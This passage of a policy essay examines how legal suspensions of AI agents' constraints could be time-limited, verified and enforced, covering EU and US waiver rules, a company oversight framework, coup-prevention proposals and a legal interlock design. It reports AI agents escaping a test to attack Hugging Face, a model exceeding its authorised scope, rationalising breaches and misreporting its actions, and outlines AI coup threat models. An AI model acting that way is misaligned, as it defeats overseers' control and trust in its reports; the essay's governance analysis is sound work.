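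The authorisation must also limit the period, the area and the people covered. The police must notify two regulators of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on national totals. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, is the strictest of the five rules because it combines prior approval with a time limit and some later disclosure.

But the 24-hour limit covers only the police's application, and the Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer. Under the same rule, agents entering 500 routers an hour could enter 12,000 before anyone had to ask a judge, and 24,000 more if the judge took another two days. If the judge then refused, deleting the results would not repair any routers the agents had broken.

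The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wanted to avoid Article 5 in a crisis would therefore have a reason to give the work to an intelligence agency. In 2020, South Africa's government similarly avoided its constitution's emergency rules by using an ordinary disaster statute.

### Using a system before the tests are finished

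The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and public benefits. A company must check such a system against the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment, before selling it or putting it into service. RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* sets out an exception for "exceptional reasons" of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. In these cases, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, may allow a specific system into service in its own country while the assessment continues.

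The regulator can do this only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception waives only the procedure. The regulator must tell the Commission and the other member states, though it can leave out sensitive police information. They have fifteen days to object. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission, but they must apply for it during or soon after the use and discard the results if the regulator refuses.

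Article 46 sets no maximum length for the authorisation, which lasts for "a limited period" while the assessment is under way. The Act requires only that the assessment finish without undue delay, so a company that works slowly extends its own exemption. If the authorisation expired on a fixed date and the company had to apply again for more time, the length of the exemption would depend less on how much delay the regulator tolerates.

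For now the exception has little practical use. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### American waivers

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, keep humans involved and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply.

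Each agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. The officer must also reassess the waiver every year, but it does not lapse if nobody does so.

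The agency that benefits from the waiver also renews it, because the official who reviews it works there. The second ground for a waiver also favours the agency, which is the main judge of what impedes its own operations. Publication is an advantage over the secret orders discussed earlier. But if the waived practice is the right of appeal, people harmed by a decision lose their simplest way to contest it. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

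The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most new ones before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense may waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no end date for the waiver and requires no outside approval. A defence law passed in December 2024 requires the department to report until 2029 to congressional committees on the weapons it has approved or given waivers.

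Under the directive, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review, in which lawyers decide whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully. This restriction is worth copying in suspension orders for AI agents, which could list the checks that nobody may lift, however urgent the mission. But Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the department could rescind the directive itself at any time.

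The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or change federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a maximum of ten years. The science office could overrule an agency that wanted to keep its regulation. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Congress would receive a yearly report. The bill expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

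Supporters of a regulatory sandbox want regulators to learn from a limited trial, and two years is a sensible length for one. But after ten years, a company would have built its business around the waiver and would be well placed to argue that the old regulation had become unworkable. The same White House office would handle every renewal, so legislators would never have to vote on one.

| Rule | Who grants the exception | How long it lasts and who renews it | What officials disclose | Status in late 2026 |
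| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(3) | A court or independent authority | As long as strictly necessary; more time needs permission under national rules | Each use to two regulators; yearly reports to the public | Applies since February 2025, in countries that permit the use |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | The market surveillance authority | Until the assessment ends; no maximum or renewal procedure | The authorisation, to the Commission and other member states | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
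| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | No end date; the same officer reassesses it yearly | The waiver to OMB within thirty days; a public summary | Issued April 2025; agencies had a year to comply |
| Defense Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary of defense | No end date or renewal procedure | Approvals and waivers, to congressional committees | Reissued in 2023; the department can rescind it |
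| SANDBOX Act | The White House science office | Two years, renewable four times by the same office | Yearly report to Congress; serious incidents within 72 hours | A bill |

Disclosure is the most common of the four conditions, although in three of the five rules it goes mainly to officials or legislators. Only Article 5 requires permission from a court or a similarly independent body. The bill has the clearest expiry date but allows the longest run of renewals. None of the five requires a legislature to vote on renewal, so none requires a larger majority each time.

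The rules are also weakest where an agent could do the most harm. Neither Europe's strict procedure nor OMB's minimum practices apply to national security. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons, but the Pentagon wrote it, grants the waivers and can repeal it. A law on suspending agents' constraints would have to cover intelligence and military agencies expressly, or it would apply mostly to the officials least likely to need restraint.

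### Counting the overrides

A private contract can also specify what a government's AI will refuse to do. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon, wrote *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* as an alternative. The framework would set two limits on the AI that a company supplies to soldiers, spies and police. Each decision to use force would require "appropriate human control", and the AI could not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom investigators had no specific reason to examine.

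A seven-member Review Body would check contracts against these limits. At least four members would come from AI research teams and two from teams involved in government work. They would usually have ten business days to review a sensitive contract, with a possible extension of ten more. If they found that it broke a limit, the company would follow these steps:

1. The Body reports the finding to the company's chief scientist within two business days.
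2. The chief scientist decides within another two business days whether to proceed anyway or refer the matter to the chief executive, who can also proceed.
3. Whoever overrides the finding explains why in writing. A new contract cannot go ahead without this explanation.
4. The Body may stand by its finding by majority vote. If six of the seven members agree, or five in a case about the use of force, it sends the dispute to a committee of the company's board, which does not have to act.
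5. A yearly report tells employees in the relevant AI units how many findings leaders overrode, which executive did it and whether the Body still disagreed.

The Body can delay a contract but cannot veto it. Turner relies on embarrassment to make executives hesitate, much as Gross does with officials who break the law openly. To stop executives from quietly abolishing the count, he would require thirty days' notice to employees before anyone dissolved the Body or cut its budget, and disclosure of any unresolved findings.

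Under the framework, the company could adjust a model's refusals and output filters for a legitimate operational need through ordinary review. But it would need the Body's approval to remove monitoring or its own ability to cut off service. This is the only matter on which the Body decides instead of advising. The distinction is sound, because people can detect and correct a mistaken change to a model's refusals only while they can still see what the model does.

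The framework is less consistent about expiry dates. The company cannot monitor AI that a customer runs on a network cut off from the outside, so the framework limits such systems to tasks like translation and makes their licences expire after twelve months. An override of a finding about weapons or profiling has no end date, although the Body reviews every active contract each year. The framework could easily apply the same twelve-month limit to overrides.

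The count would stay inside the company. A lawyer would attend every meeting so that the company could treat the records as confidential legal advice. The framework presents this as a benefit because the company could release the records to defend itself in court but refuse to give them to an opponent. American courts often resist such selective use. Even so, a person whom the AI had profiled illegally would have trouble learning that the Review Body had objected. The number of overrides also wouldn't show how many people they affected, since one override could affect ten people or ten million.

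Employees would learn more, because anyone assigned to a project could ask whether leaders had overridden a finding about it. They could then refuse, without penalty, to keep working on it. This would preserve some of people's ability to refuse, which O'Keefe and colleagues fear losing. If AI agents took over the engineers' work, this protection would matter less each year because agents would not ask about overrides.

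The best argument against the proposal is that it stalled inside Google. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that he sent it to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that it went no further before Google signed its own deal. About 250 employees had already petitioned Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, about the dispute. Turner says he proposed Dean as head of the Review Body, but Dean did not champion the plan. This is one participant's account of a disagreement that led him to resign. It still shows a weakness in voluntary oversight, because executives who want to accept a contract have little reason to create a body that will count their overrides.

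Employees had plenty of publicity and still failed to stop the deal, so any effect of an internal yearly count would probably be modest. Their failure does not show that the count would be useless, because they did not have one.

Fortune (2026) quotes Turner as writing that under the deal Google "can't veto usage" and commits to modifying its safety filters for the government. If he described the terms correctly, a customer can get a model's safeguards loosened by contract. Such a contract falls outside the five legal waivers, but it is closer than any of them to suspending an agent's refusal.

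Jordan Ryan, who has worked for three decades in countries recovering from conflict, asks in *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026) for the outside scrutiny that Turner's plan lacks. He wants legislators to create technical review bodies with security clearance to check that the safeguards promised in a contract work in classified systems. He also wants developers to report publicly which safeguards their government contracts include and which they waive. But the executive usually controls security clearances, so it could deny the reviewers access or remove one who asked awkward questions. Legislators would need to give the reviewers a right of access that the agency under review could not withdraw.

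### Rules meant to prevent a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that a head of state, general or company executive could use highly capable AI to seize power with little human help. It proposes eight candidate rules for legitimate use of AI, though it is very uncertain which would work best. The first is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Others would stop any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup, require several independent suppliers for military systems, and keep government AI from serving a political party's interests.

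The rules contain no procedure for suspending an agent's obedience to the law. Forethought wants military AI systems to "robustly refuse" illegal orders. More tentatively, it raises the idea of banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at home. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and they could refuse to shoot. Such a ban is useful because no emergency vote or signature could lift it, though Forethought warns that it could have dangerous edge cases and would need extensive testing.

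Some of its safeguards resemble the four conditions. Several people might have to approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. A larger change in military objectives could need more approvals than a small one. Ackerman's escalator raises the threshold over time. Raising it with the size of the decision suits AI agents better, since they can do great damage before the first renewal is due. In the router case, one official might be enough to approve entry to a hundred routers, but entry to a hundred thousand might require the agreement of several, including someone outside the agency.

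Some activities could be either legitimate or dangerous, such as training an AI model without safeguards in order to study it. Forethought suggests that the developer could allow the work, log it and review it later, or require several people to sign off first. Later review is quicker, but it may come too late to stop the work. Forethought favours stricter rules for projects that use a lot of computing power.

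It also raises a problem for anyone who wants a court or panel to control suspensions. If developers train every government agent to accept whatever a committee says the law means, the committee could take power by ruling that the law puts it in command. People accept a supreme court's rulings partly because they would ignore it if it claimed to run the army, whereas a fully deferential agent would obey. So a suspension should require a judge's approval, but some actions should stay prohibited even with that approval.

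The main weakness of these rules, as Forethought recognises, is that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. Its best reply is that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity appears, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. It also argues that other powerful groups would resist losing safeguards that protect them, and that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own.

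Events in 2026 weakened the last of these arguments. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and rivals agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. A government that cannot rewrite one supplier's terms may still be able to choose another. A statute that bound every supplier would prevent this, but the legislature would have to pass it before the crisis.

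### Logs, alerts and legislation

Forethought's later article proposes that legislators require comprehensive logs of how agencies use AI and give those logs the legal status of federal records. US officials can lawfully destroy such records only under disposal rules that the national archivist approves. This would make it harder for an official to claim that deleting an AI agent's log was routine, though it would not have physically protected the CIA's interrogation tapes. Companies cannot easily keep the logs instead, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

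It also suggests that software should automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Other ideas include more auditors for national security work and protection for staff who report problems to Congress. Forethought wants a plan ready in case a crisis leads the government to run its own AI project, and the plan should include outside audits and a sunset clause. Writing it early makes sense because the legislators who passed the PATRIOT Act had little time to design safeguards.

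Congress could put these rules in the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass anyway. It can also use those bills to extend a power, as it did when renewing Section 702.

Forethought concedes that its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and takes seriously the worry that a democracy could fall behind its rivals. That objection has some force against rules that require several people to approve an urgent action, but much less against logging, which an agency can do while the AI agents work.

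A more practical problem with automatic alerts is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's agents take ten million actions a day and ten of them are abuses. Software that catches all ten but wrongly flags one legitimate action in 10,000 would send about 1,010 alerts, and only 1% would be real. A congressional committee could not investigate a thousand alerts a day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. An intermediate office would have to sort the alerts first, and the agency that runs the agents should not control that office.

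### End dates for emergency systems

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, come closest to proposing the four conditions for AI. They argue that some AI systems now shape society so much that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and businesses. They do not claim that AI systems are persons. They also argue that AI lets a government extend its emergency powers faster and further, and that systems kept in place after a crisis make exceptional authority seem normal. Their examples include contact-tracing apps, expanded predictive policing and automated refusals of benefits.

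They suggest four safeguards: sunset clauses that automatically end emergency AI systems, independent boards that can revoke permission, compulsory public reports on the state's use of AI, and laws that separate a temporary response from a permanent power. The boards are a useful addition to Ackerman's timetable because a board that met every day could stop a bad operation the same day, while a legislature may have to wait weeks for its next renewal vote.

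But these examples are brief and don't specify a duration, a rule for renewal or a method of appointing the boards. Whether such safeguards work depends on those details. President Bush's surveillance programme lasted for years despite its end dates, because he could renew it himself. If a president could appoint and dismiss the board's members, the board's power to revoke permission would be of little use in the cases that mattered most.

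When a general-purpose agent is given an emergency power, the end date has to attach to the order granting that power rather than to the agent. A government can switch off a contact-tracing app when the emergency is over because the app has only one purpose. But an agency might use the same general-purpose agent to clean routers, answer letters and check invoices, and it would not shut that agent down just because one emergency power had expired. Officials could also argue that the agent was no longer an emergency system.

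The claim that emergency systems tend to stay in place also needs qualifying. Britain closed the contact-tracing app for England and Wales in April 2023. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves describe another system that ended quickly. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. There was no sunset clause, but the government abandoned those grades within days because students could see their results and protested.

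## How an AI agent could check an order and stop when it expires

An end date in a suspension order restrains an AI agent only if something checks the date before the agent acts. The agent, or a program that controls it, must be able to tell a genuine order from a claim that one exists. It must work out what the order permits, check each act against those limits beforehand, and know whether the order is still in force. If the order does not cover the act, the agent must stop.

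O'Keefe and colleagues would build these checks into the agent, as part of its disposition to follow the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a separate program that controls what the agent can do. In this design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry first ties every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. A "legal interlock" then checks each legally significant act against machine-readable legal documents before the agent can carry it out.

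Blycha and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, since a law-following agent would attempt fewer acts that the interlock has to block. The interlock matters most when an official has switched off the agent's disposition to follow the law, because an interlock that the agent cannot alter could still enforce the order's end date. It can block only acts that pass through it, however, and whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be able to retrain the model and run it without an interlock.

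### Verifying the issuer

Suppose, as before, that a judge lets a cyber agency's agents delete one piece of malware from 4,000 listed routers within fourteen days. She signs the order digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text, because changing even one word makes the check fail.

A valid signature does not prove that the signer had the legal power to issue the order. A tax official's signature might be genuine, but a tax official has no power to suspend the computer-access law. The agent also needs a list of the offices that may issue each kind of order. The legislature should set that list, and the agency that wants the suspension should not be able to edit it.

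AULA's "conjunction clause" could make prior approval a technical requirement. Several named parties each contribute part of a digital credential, and the act goes ahead only when enough of them have done so. Blycha and colleagues give the example of a military commander and a legal officer who must both approve a class of attack. A suspension law could require the agency's director and the judge to approve in the same way, so the agents could not begin until both had agreed.

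Informal approvals are much less reliable. Blycha and colleagues point out that when a manager approves an agent's request in a workplace chat, it may be unclear whether the manager had the authority to approve it, and someone can later edit or delete the message. If someone claims in a message that a court has approved an operation, the agent should keep following ordinary law and ask for the signed order.

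### Comparing each act with the order

An agent can apply some of the limits in the router order mechanically, but others need judgment.

| Limit in the order | What the agent or interlock compares | What happens in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 listed routers | The router's serial number with the list | The agent stays out |
| One piece of malware | The file's digital fingerprint with the one in the order | The agent leaves the file alone |
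| Fourteen days | The end date with a clock the agent cannot change | The agent stays out |
| No more intrusion than necessary | The planned commands with the purpose of the order | A named official decides |

AULA checks exact limits with fixed code and the rest with a "semantic evaluator" that interprets ordinary language. Each check allows the act, denies it, refers it to a responsible person, or forwards the question to the system that manages the agent. A machine-learning component can make the result stricter but can never turn a refusal into permission. Any suspension law should include the same rule, so that an error in the learned component can never override a fixed limit.

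Small error rates matter at this scale. If an agent makes ten judgments at each of the 4,000 routers and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will make 40 mistakes in a fortnight. If it also refers 1% of its judgments to an official, the official will receive 400 questions, or about 29 a day. A hundred such operations would produce nearly 3,000 questions a day, and Blycha and colleagues warn that tired reviewers start to approve requests by reflex. They propose capping the number of questions and narrowing the agent's permission whenever it exceeds the cap.

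An order also fails if it relies on a distinction the system cannot make. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An order that let agents enter only routers "owned by businesses" would cause a similar problem, because an agent often cannot tell from outside who owns a router. If it guessed, it would enter homes the judge meant to protect.

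Drafters will leave things out, too. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online business, stays under its spending limit and deals only with approved parties, but misleads customers about prices. Its fixed limits don't cover the deception. A suspension order should therefore permit only the acts it lists and leave everything else under ordinary law, so that a gap in the drafting leads the agent to refuse.

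There is some evidence that a layer of rules outside a model can make its behaviour more consistent. Blycha and colleagues cite an Australian study in which researchers put such a layer around ten models that answered questions for public bodies. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, and every model became more accurate about what to refuse. But the researchers used a fixed version of the rules and did not test what happened when a rule expired. The setting was also much simpler than one in which an agent acts on thousands of machines. AULA itself still needs testing, which Blycha and colleagues list among their open questions.

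### Expiry, withdrawal and lost contact

An agent can obey an end date without hearing from anyone, because it has had the date from the start. Withdrawing an order is harder, because the agent has to be told. AULA therefore gives each agent a time-limited credential. If the agent loses contact with the system that manages it, its authority narrows or ends when the credential expires.

The longer that time is, the more an agent can do after a withdrawal it has not received. An agent that enters 500 routers an hour could enter up to 500 more if it renews its credential every hour, or about 42 if it renews every five minutes. With frequent renewal, a brief network fault interrupts legitimate work, but a pause is a minor drawback for most router cleaning. Losing contact should always put the agent back under ordinary law, because otherwise a broken connection would extend the order without anyone's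 approval.

A stop that depends on a person may come late. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. A monitoring system raised the alarm after fifteen minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the training run. During a delay that long, the router agent could enter 1,250 more routers. An automatic end date removes this delay at expiry, though officials would still have to act quickly to stop an agent that misbehaved before then.

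Companies that deal with the agent also need to be told when its authority is withdrawn. Under the common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to outsiders who deal with it in good faith without knowing its authority has ended. An internet provider that kept helping the agency's agents might have a similar defence. AULA would also send the withdrawal to the other parties' interlocks, so that those parties could refuse the agent and could not easily claim ignorance later.

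### Unfinished work, open access and stored data

An agent that stops immediately can do damage. Perez notes that anyone can stop an escalator with a red button, but operators must shut down an industrial plant in sequence. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a procedure for halting them "in a safe state". Perez observes that such rules rarely explain what counts as safe.

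For a router, a safe state could mean that the owner's internet connection works and the agent has no way back in. An agent can usually reach that state before the order expires if it plans ahead. If an update takes up to twenty minutes, the agent should not begin one in the last half hour. The order's saving clause for unfinished work could then cover only a short list of closing acts, such as restoring saved settings and disconnecting. If a router still did not work, the agency could ask its owner for consent or the judge for a new order.

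When the order expires, the agent may still hold passwords, open connections, copies of files or notes that describe the inside of a home network. The agency should have to cancel the access, and the order should set a date for deleting the data, except for sealed records kept for reviewers. AULA would attach legal conditions to each set of data and check them whenever an agent tried to use it, but this check works only for registered data that agents use through an interlock. Deleting the files does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so from the start the order should forbid the agency to train models on the data.

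### Copies and sub-agents

An AI agent can start other agents to share its work, including copies of itself. If one agent started fifty sub-agents on the thirteenth day, none of them should be able to work on the fifteenth. Under AULA, each sub-agent receives a credential derived from its creator's and can never have wider authority than its creator. Cancelling the creator's credential also cancels those derived from it. The order can also cap the number of sub-agents, and no agent may approve a request from a sub-agent it created.

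A copy made outside these rules would have no valid credential, and every bank or company that checked would refuse to deal with it. This safeguard works well for payments and contracts but poorly for the router operation, because an infected router does not check for a credential before granting access. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system cannot prevent people from running openly available models on hardware outside it.

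For those cases, someone must be able to cut off the computers or network connections the agents use. Perez argues that agents stopped in one place can continue elsewhere, because many actors share control of the system. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If the router agents ran on several companies' servers, a judge who withdrew the order would have to reach all the companies.

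Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop AI systems in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart. He also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI, so the resulting percentages are approximate. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, while for informational and economic harms it was mostly legal or institutional.

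Perez would require a working way to stop an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it, and would give officials emergency authority over the infrastructure. A suspension order could likewise name every company that hosts the agents and require each to cut them off when the order ends. The agents should then need a new signed order before they restart.

### When a court and the executive disagree

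Suppose that on the sixth day a court declares the router order void. The agency's lawyers reply that the court had no jurisdiction and that the order stands. Half the routers are clean, and each agent has to decide whether to enter the next one.

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law to check an order. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could destabilize the legal order. They also want a way to tell whether an agent is honestly trying to interpret the law or inventing an excuse. In some cases, the law may have no definite answer.

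They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide, because people already accept courts as the authority on disputed law. Similarly, when American federal judges apply state law to a question the state's courts have not settled, they estimate how the state's highest court would rule. It would be improper for them to count on one of that court's judges being easy to bribe, and an agent should likewise ignore the chance of winning through perjury, intimidation or hidden evidence.

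An agent can usefully predict how a court would rule on a question that no court has answered, such as whether permission to delete malware includes changing a router's settings. Once a court has issued a binding judgment, the agent should treat it as the law until a higher court suspends or reverses it. Suppose a court rules against the router order, and the agent calculates a 70% chance that an appeal court will reverse the decision. If the agent carried on for that reason, the routers' owners would be unprotected during the only days when the ruling could protect them.

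Prediction also gives little guidance on rules that bind the executive but are unlikely to reach a court. Government lawyers usually interpret those rules. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, but usually delegates this power to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring agents to refuse to follow some of these interpretations would intrude on the president's authority, and leave the question open.

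An agent instructed to follow the executive's lawyers would not always get one answer, either. In 2004, the Justice Department's lawyers and President Bush's own counsel disagreed over renewing his surveillance programme, and such an agent would have had to choose between them.

A sensible rule for suspensions would require more agreement to release an agent from the law than to bring it back under the law. The agent would start only when both the agency and the judge had approved, and would stop as soon as either the agency or a competent court withdrew the order. In the router case, pausing by mistake leaves malware in place for a few more days, while continuing by mistake means illegally entering perhaps thousands of routers, which nobody can undo. The agent should stop even if the agency objects to the court's jurisdiction, because courts normally decide their own jurisdiction, subject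 to appeal.

This rule would give individual judges a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against letting a single trial judge change the law for every agent, since even an honest judge may have unusual views. A ruling against one order should therefore stop only the agents working under that order, and an appeal court should be available within hours. The legislature could list safety tasks that agents may finish in the meantime, so that a legal dispute doesn't leave a hospital's network half repaired.

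Somebody also has to tell the agents that the court has ruled. Under AULA, the documents that govern an agent can refer to court decisions, and a reversal changes their status in the system. The courts should publish these updates directly, because an agency that controlled them could delay the update for a ruling it disliked. AULA also records which version of the law the agent applied to each act. If a court later held that the router order had never been valid, this record would show that the agent had relied on an apparently valid order on the fifth day. That would help a court decide who was at fault, though it would not make the entry lawful.

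### How current models respond to emergencies

Experiments can partly settle whether an agent can judge an emergency for itself. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues tested eleven language models on situations in which a government restricts people's rights. Their 144 scenarios covered 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each with a minor and a severe restriction in three circumstances (no emergency, civil unrest and a natural disaster). They translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152.

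The models wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Without an emergency, most models' answers about severe restrictions scored very low. Civil unrest raised the scores moderately, and natural disasters raised them much more. Models also endorsed minor restrictions more readily than severe ones. This pattern is reasonable up to a point, since a flood may justify an evacuation order that would be indefensible on an ordinary day.

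The answers also changed for reasons that should have no bearing on the law. Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an average score of 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Samway and colleagues then told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this changed the average score by 3.10 points on a scale spanning four points. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 2.27 without an instruction to almost 5 when told to defend government authority. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant and stayed at 2.4.

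The scoring was imprecise. Two people who rated 100 of the answers agreed exactly on 56% and came within one point on 95%. This imprecision casts doubt on small differences but could hardly explain a three-point shift. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

More importantly, the models were only giving opinions. They had no signed order to check and no power to act, so the study did not measure whether they would obey the law. It does give a strong reason not to let the agent make decisions about emergencies. Whoever runs an agent usually writes its standing instructions, and in this study one sentence of them reversed many models' views. The agent should check whether a valid order exists, and a judge should decide whether the flood or the cyberattack justifies it.

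### Staying within authorised scope

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. An inspector who relied on such a model's own report could miss a breach of a suspension order.

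Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. The same tension would arise when a suspension order expires, because an agent that has learned to push past obstacles may treat the deadline as another obstacle. These press accounts show that the problem exists, but not how often the model exceeded its authority.

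The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested less extensively. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued even after the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes recognised that an act was outside its permission and did it anyway, reasoning that the act was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

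This kind of rationalisation worries O'Keefe and colleagues. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The percentages therefore do not predict how often it would exceed a real order. Still, a model can evidently understand a limit and ignore it, so clearer wording alone will not make an agent obey a suspension order. An outside check that the agent cannot overrule should enforce the exact limits (the list of routers, the number of entries and the end date).

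According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. For suspension orders, that training would have to reward an agent for leaving a job unfinished when its authority ends. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

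None of these tests gave an agent a valid order that expired during the work. Researchers could run such a test with simulated routers. They would give one group of agents an order that lasted the whole task, give a second group one that expired halfway, and withdraw a third group's order without warning. They could then count the routers each agent entered after losing permission and the routers it left broken, and check whether its sub-agents stopped too. Running the test with and without an outside interlock would show how much of the restraint came from the agent itself.

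## The four conditions working together

Suppose that a legislature writes all four conditions into one suspension law, and the cyber agency uses it to clean the infected routers. A warrant would let the agency's agents find and delete the malware. The agency also wants them to change each router's settings so that the hackers cannot return, and judges in this country have no power to authorise repairs. An order under the new law makes the repairs lawful for a limited time, so the agents can do the work without losing their disposition to follow the law. The numbers in the law are invented:

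- In an emergency the agency's director may start alone, for 48 hours and on at most 200 routers. The agents may make only changes that they can reverse.
- To go further, she needs a judge's approval. The judge also hears an advocate for the owners, who can see the agency's evidence. The order ends fourteen days after the urgent start.
- Each renewal lasts up to 60 days and covers a new list of routers, which a judge must also approve. The first renewal needs a simple majority of the legislature, the second needs 60% and any later one needs two-thirds. A simple majority can end the suspension at any time.
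- The list stays secret for 180 days after the judge first approves it. The owners then receive notice, and an inspector publishes a report within three months.

### From request to report

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who can stop it | What the agents do then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March, 9 a.m. | The director signs an urgent order for 200 routers | The director or the duty judge; the agents refuse if the signature or list is invalid | Put the current router in working order and disconnect |
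| 3 March, 9 a.m. | The judge approves a list of 4,000 routers | The judge, by refusing or by not ruling in time | Stay out, unless the judge orders them to restore old settings |
| 15 March, 9 a.m. | The order expires | Nobody needs to act | Stop, having finished their last repair beforehand |
| 18 March | The legislature renews the suspension by simple majority, and the judge approves a new list | Half the legislators, or the judge | Remain under ordinary law |
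| 17 May | A second renewal gets 56% of the vote and fails | More than 40% of legislators | Stop, and lose their access to the routers |
| 30 August | The owners receive notice | Owners can ask a court to ban further entries or award compensation | Obey the ruling and leave the logs untouched |
| 30 November | The inspector publishes her report | The legislature can repeal the law; prosecutors can charge the director | Refuse any new order under a repealed law |

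For most owners on the first list, the judge's decision is the last chance to keep the agents out of their routers. At 500 routers an hour, the agents could enter the other 3,800 by late afternoon on 3 March, twelve days before the order expires. Expiry and the renewal votes protect only the people whose routers the agency wants to enter later. The judge could keep more control by releasing the list in stages, with 500 routers on the first day and the rest once the agency has shown that those 500 still work.

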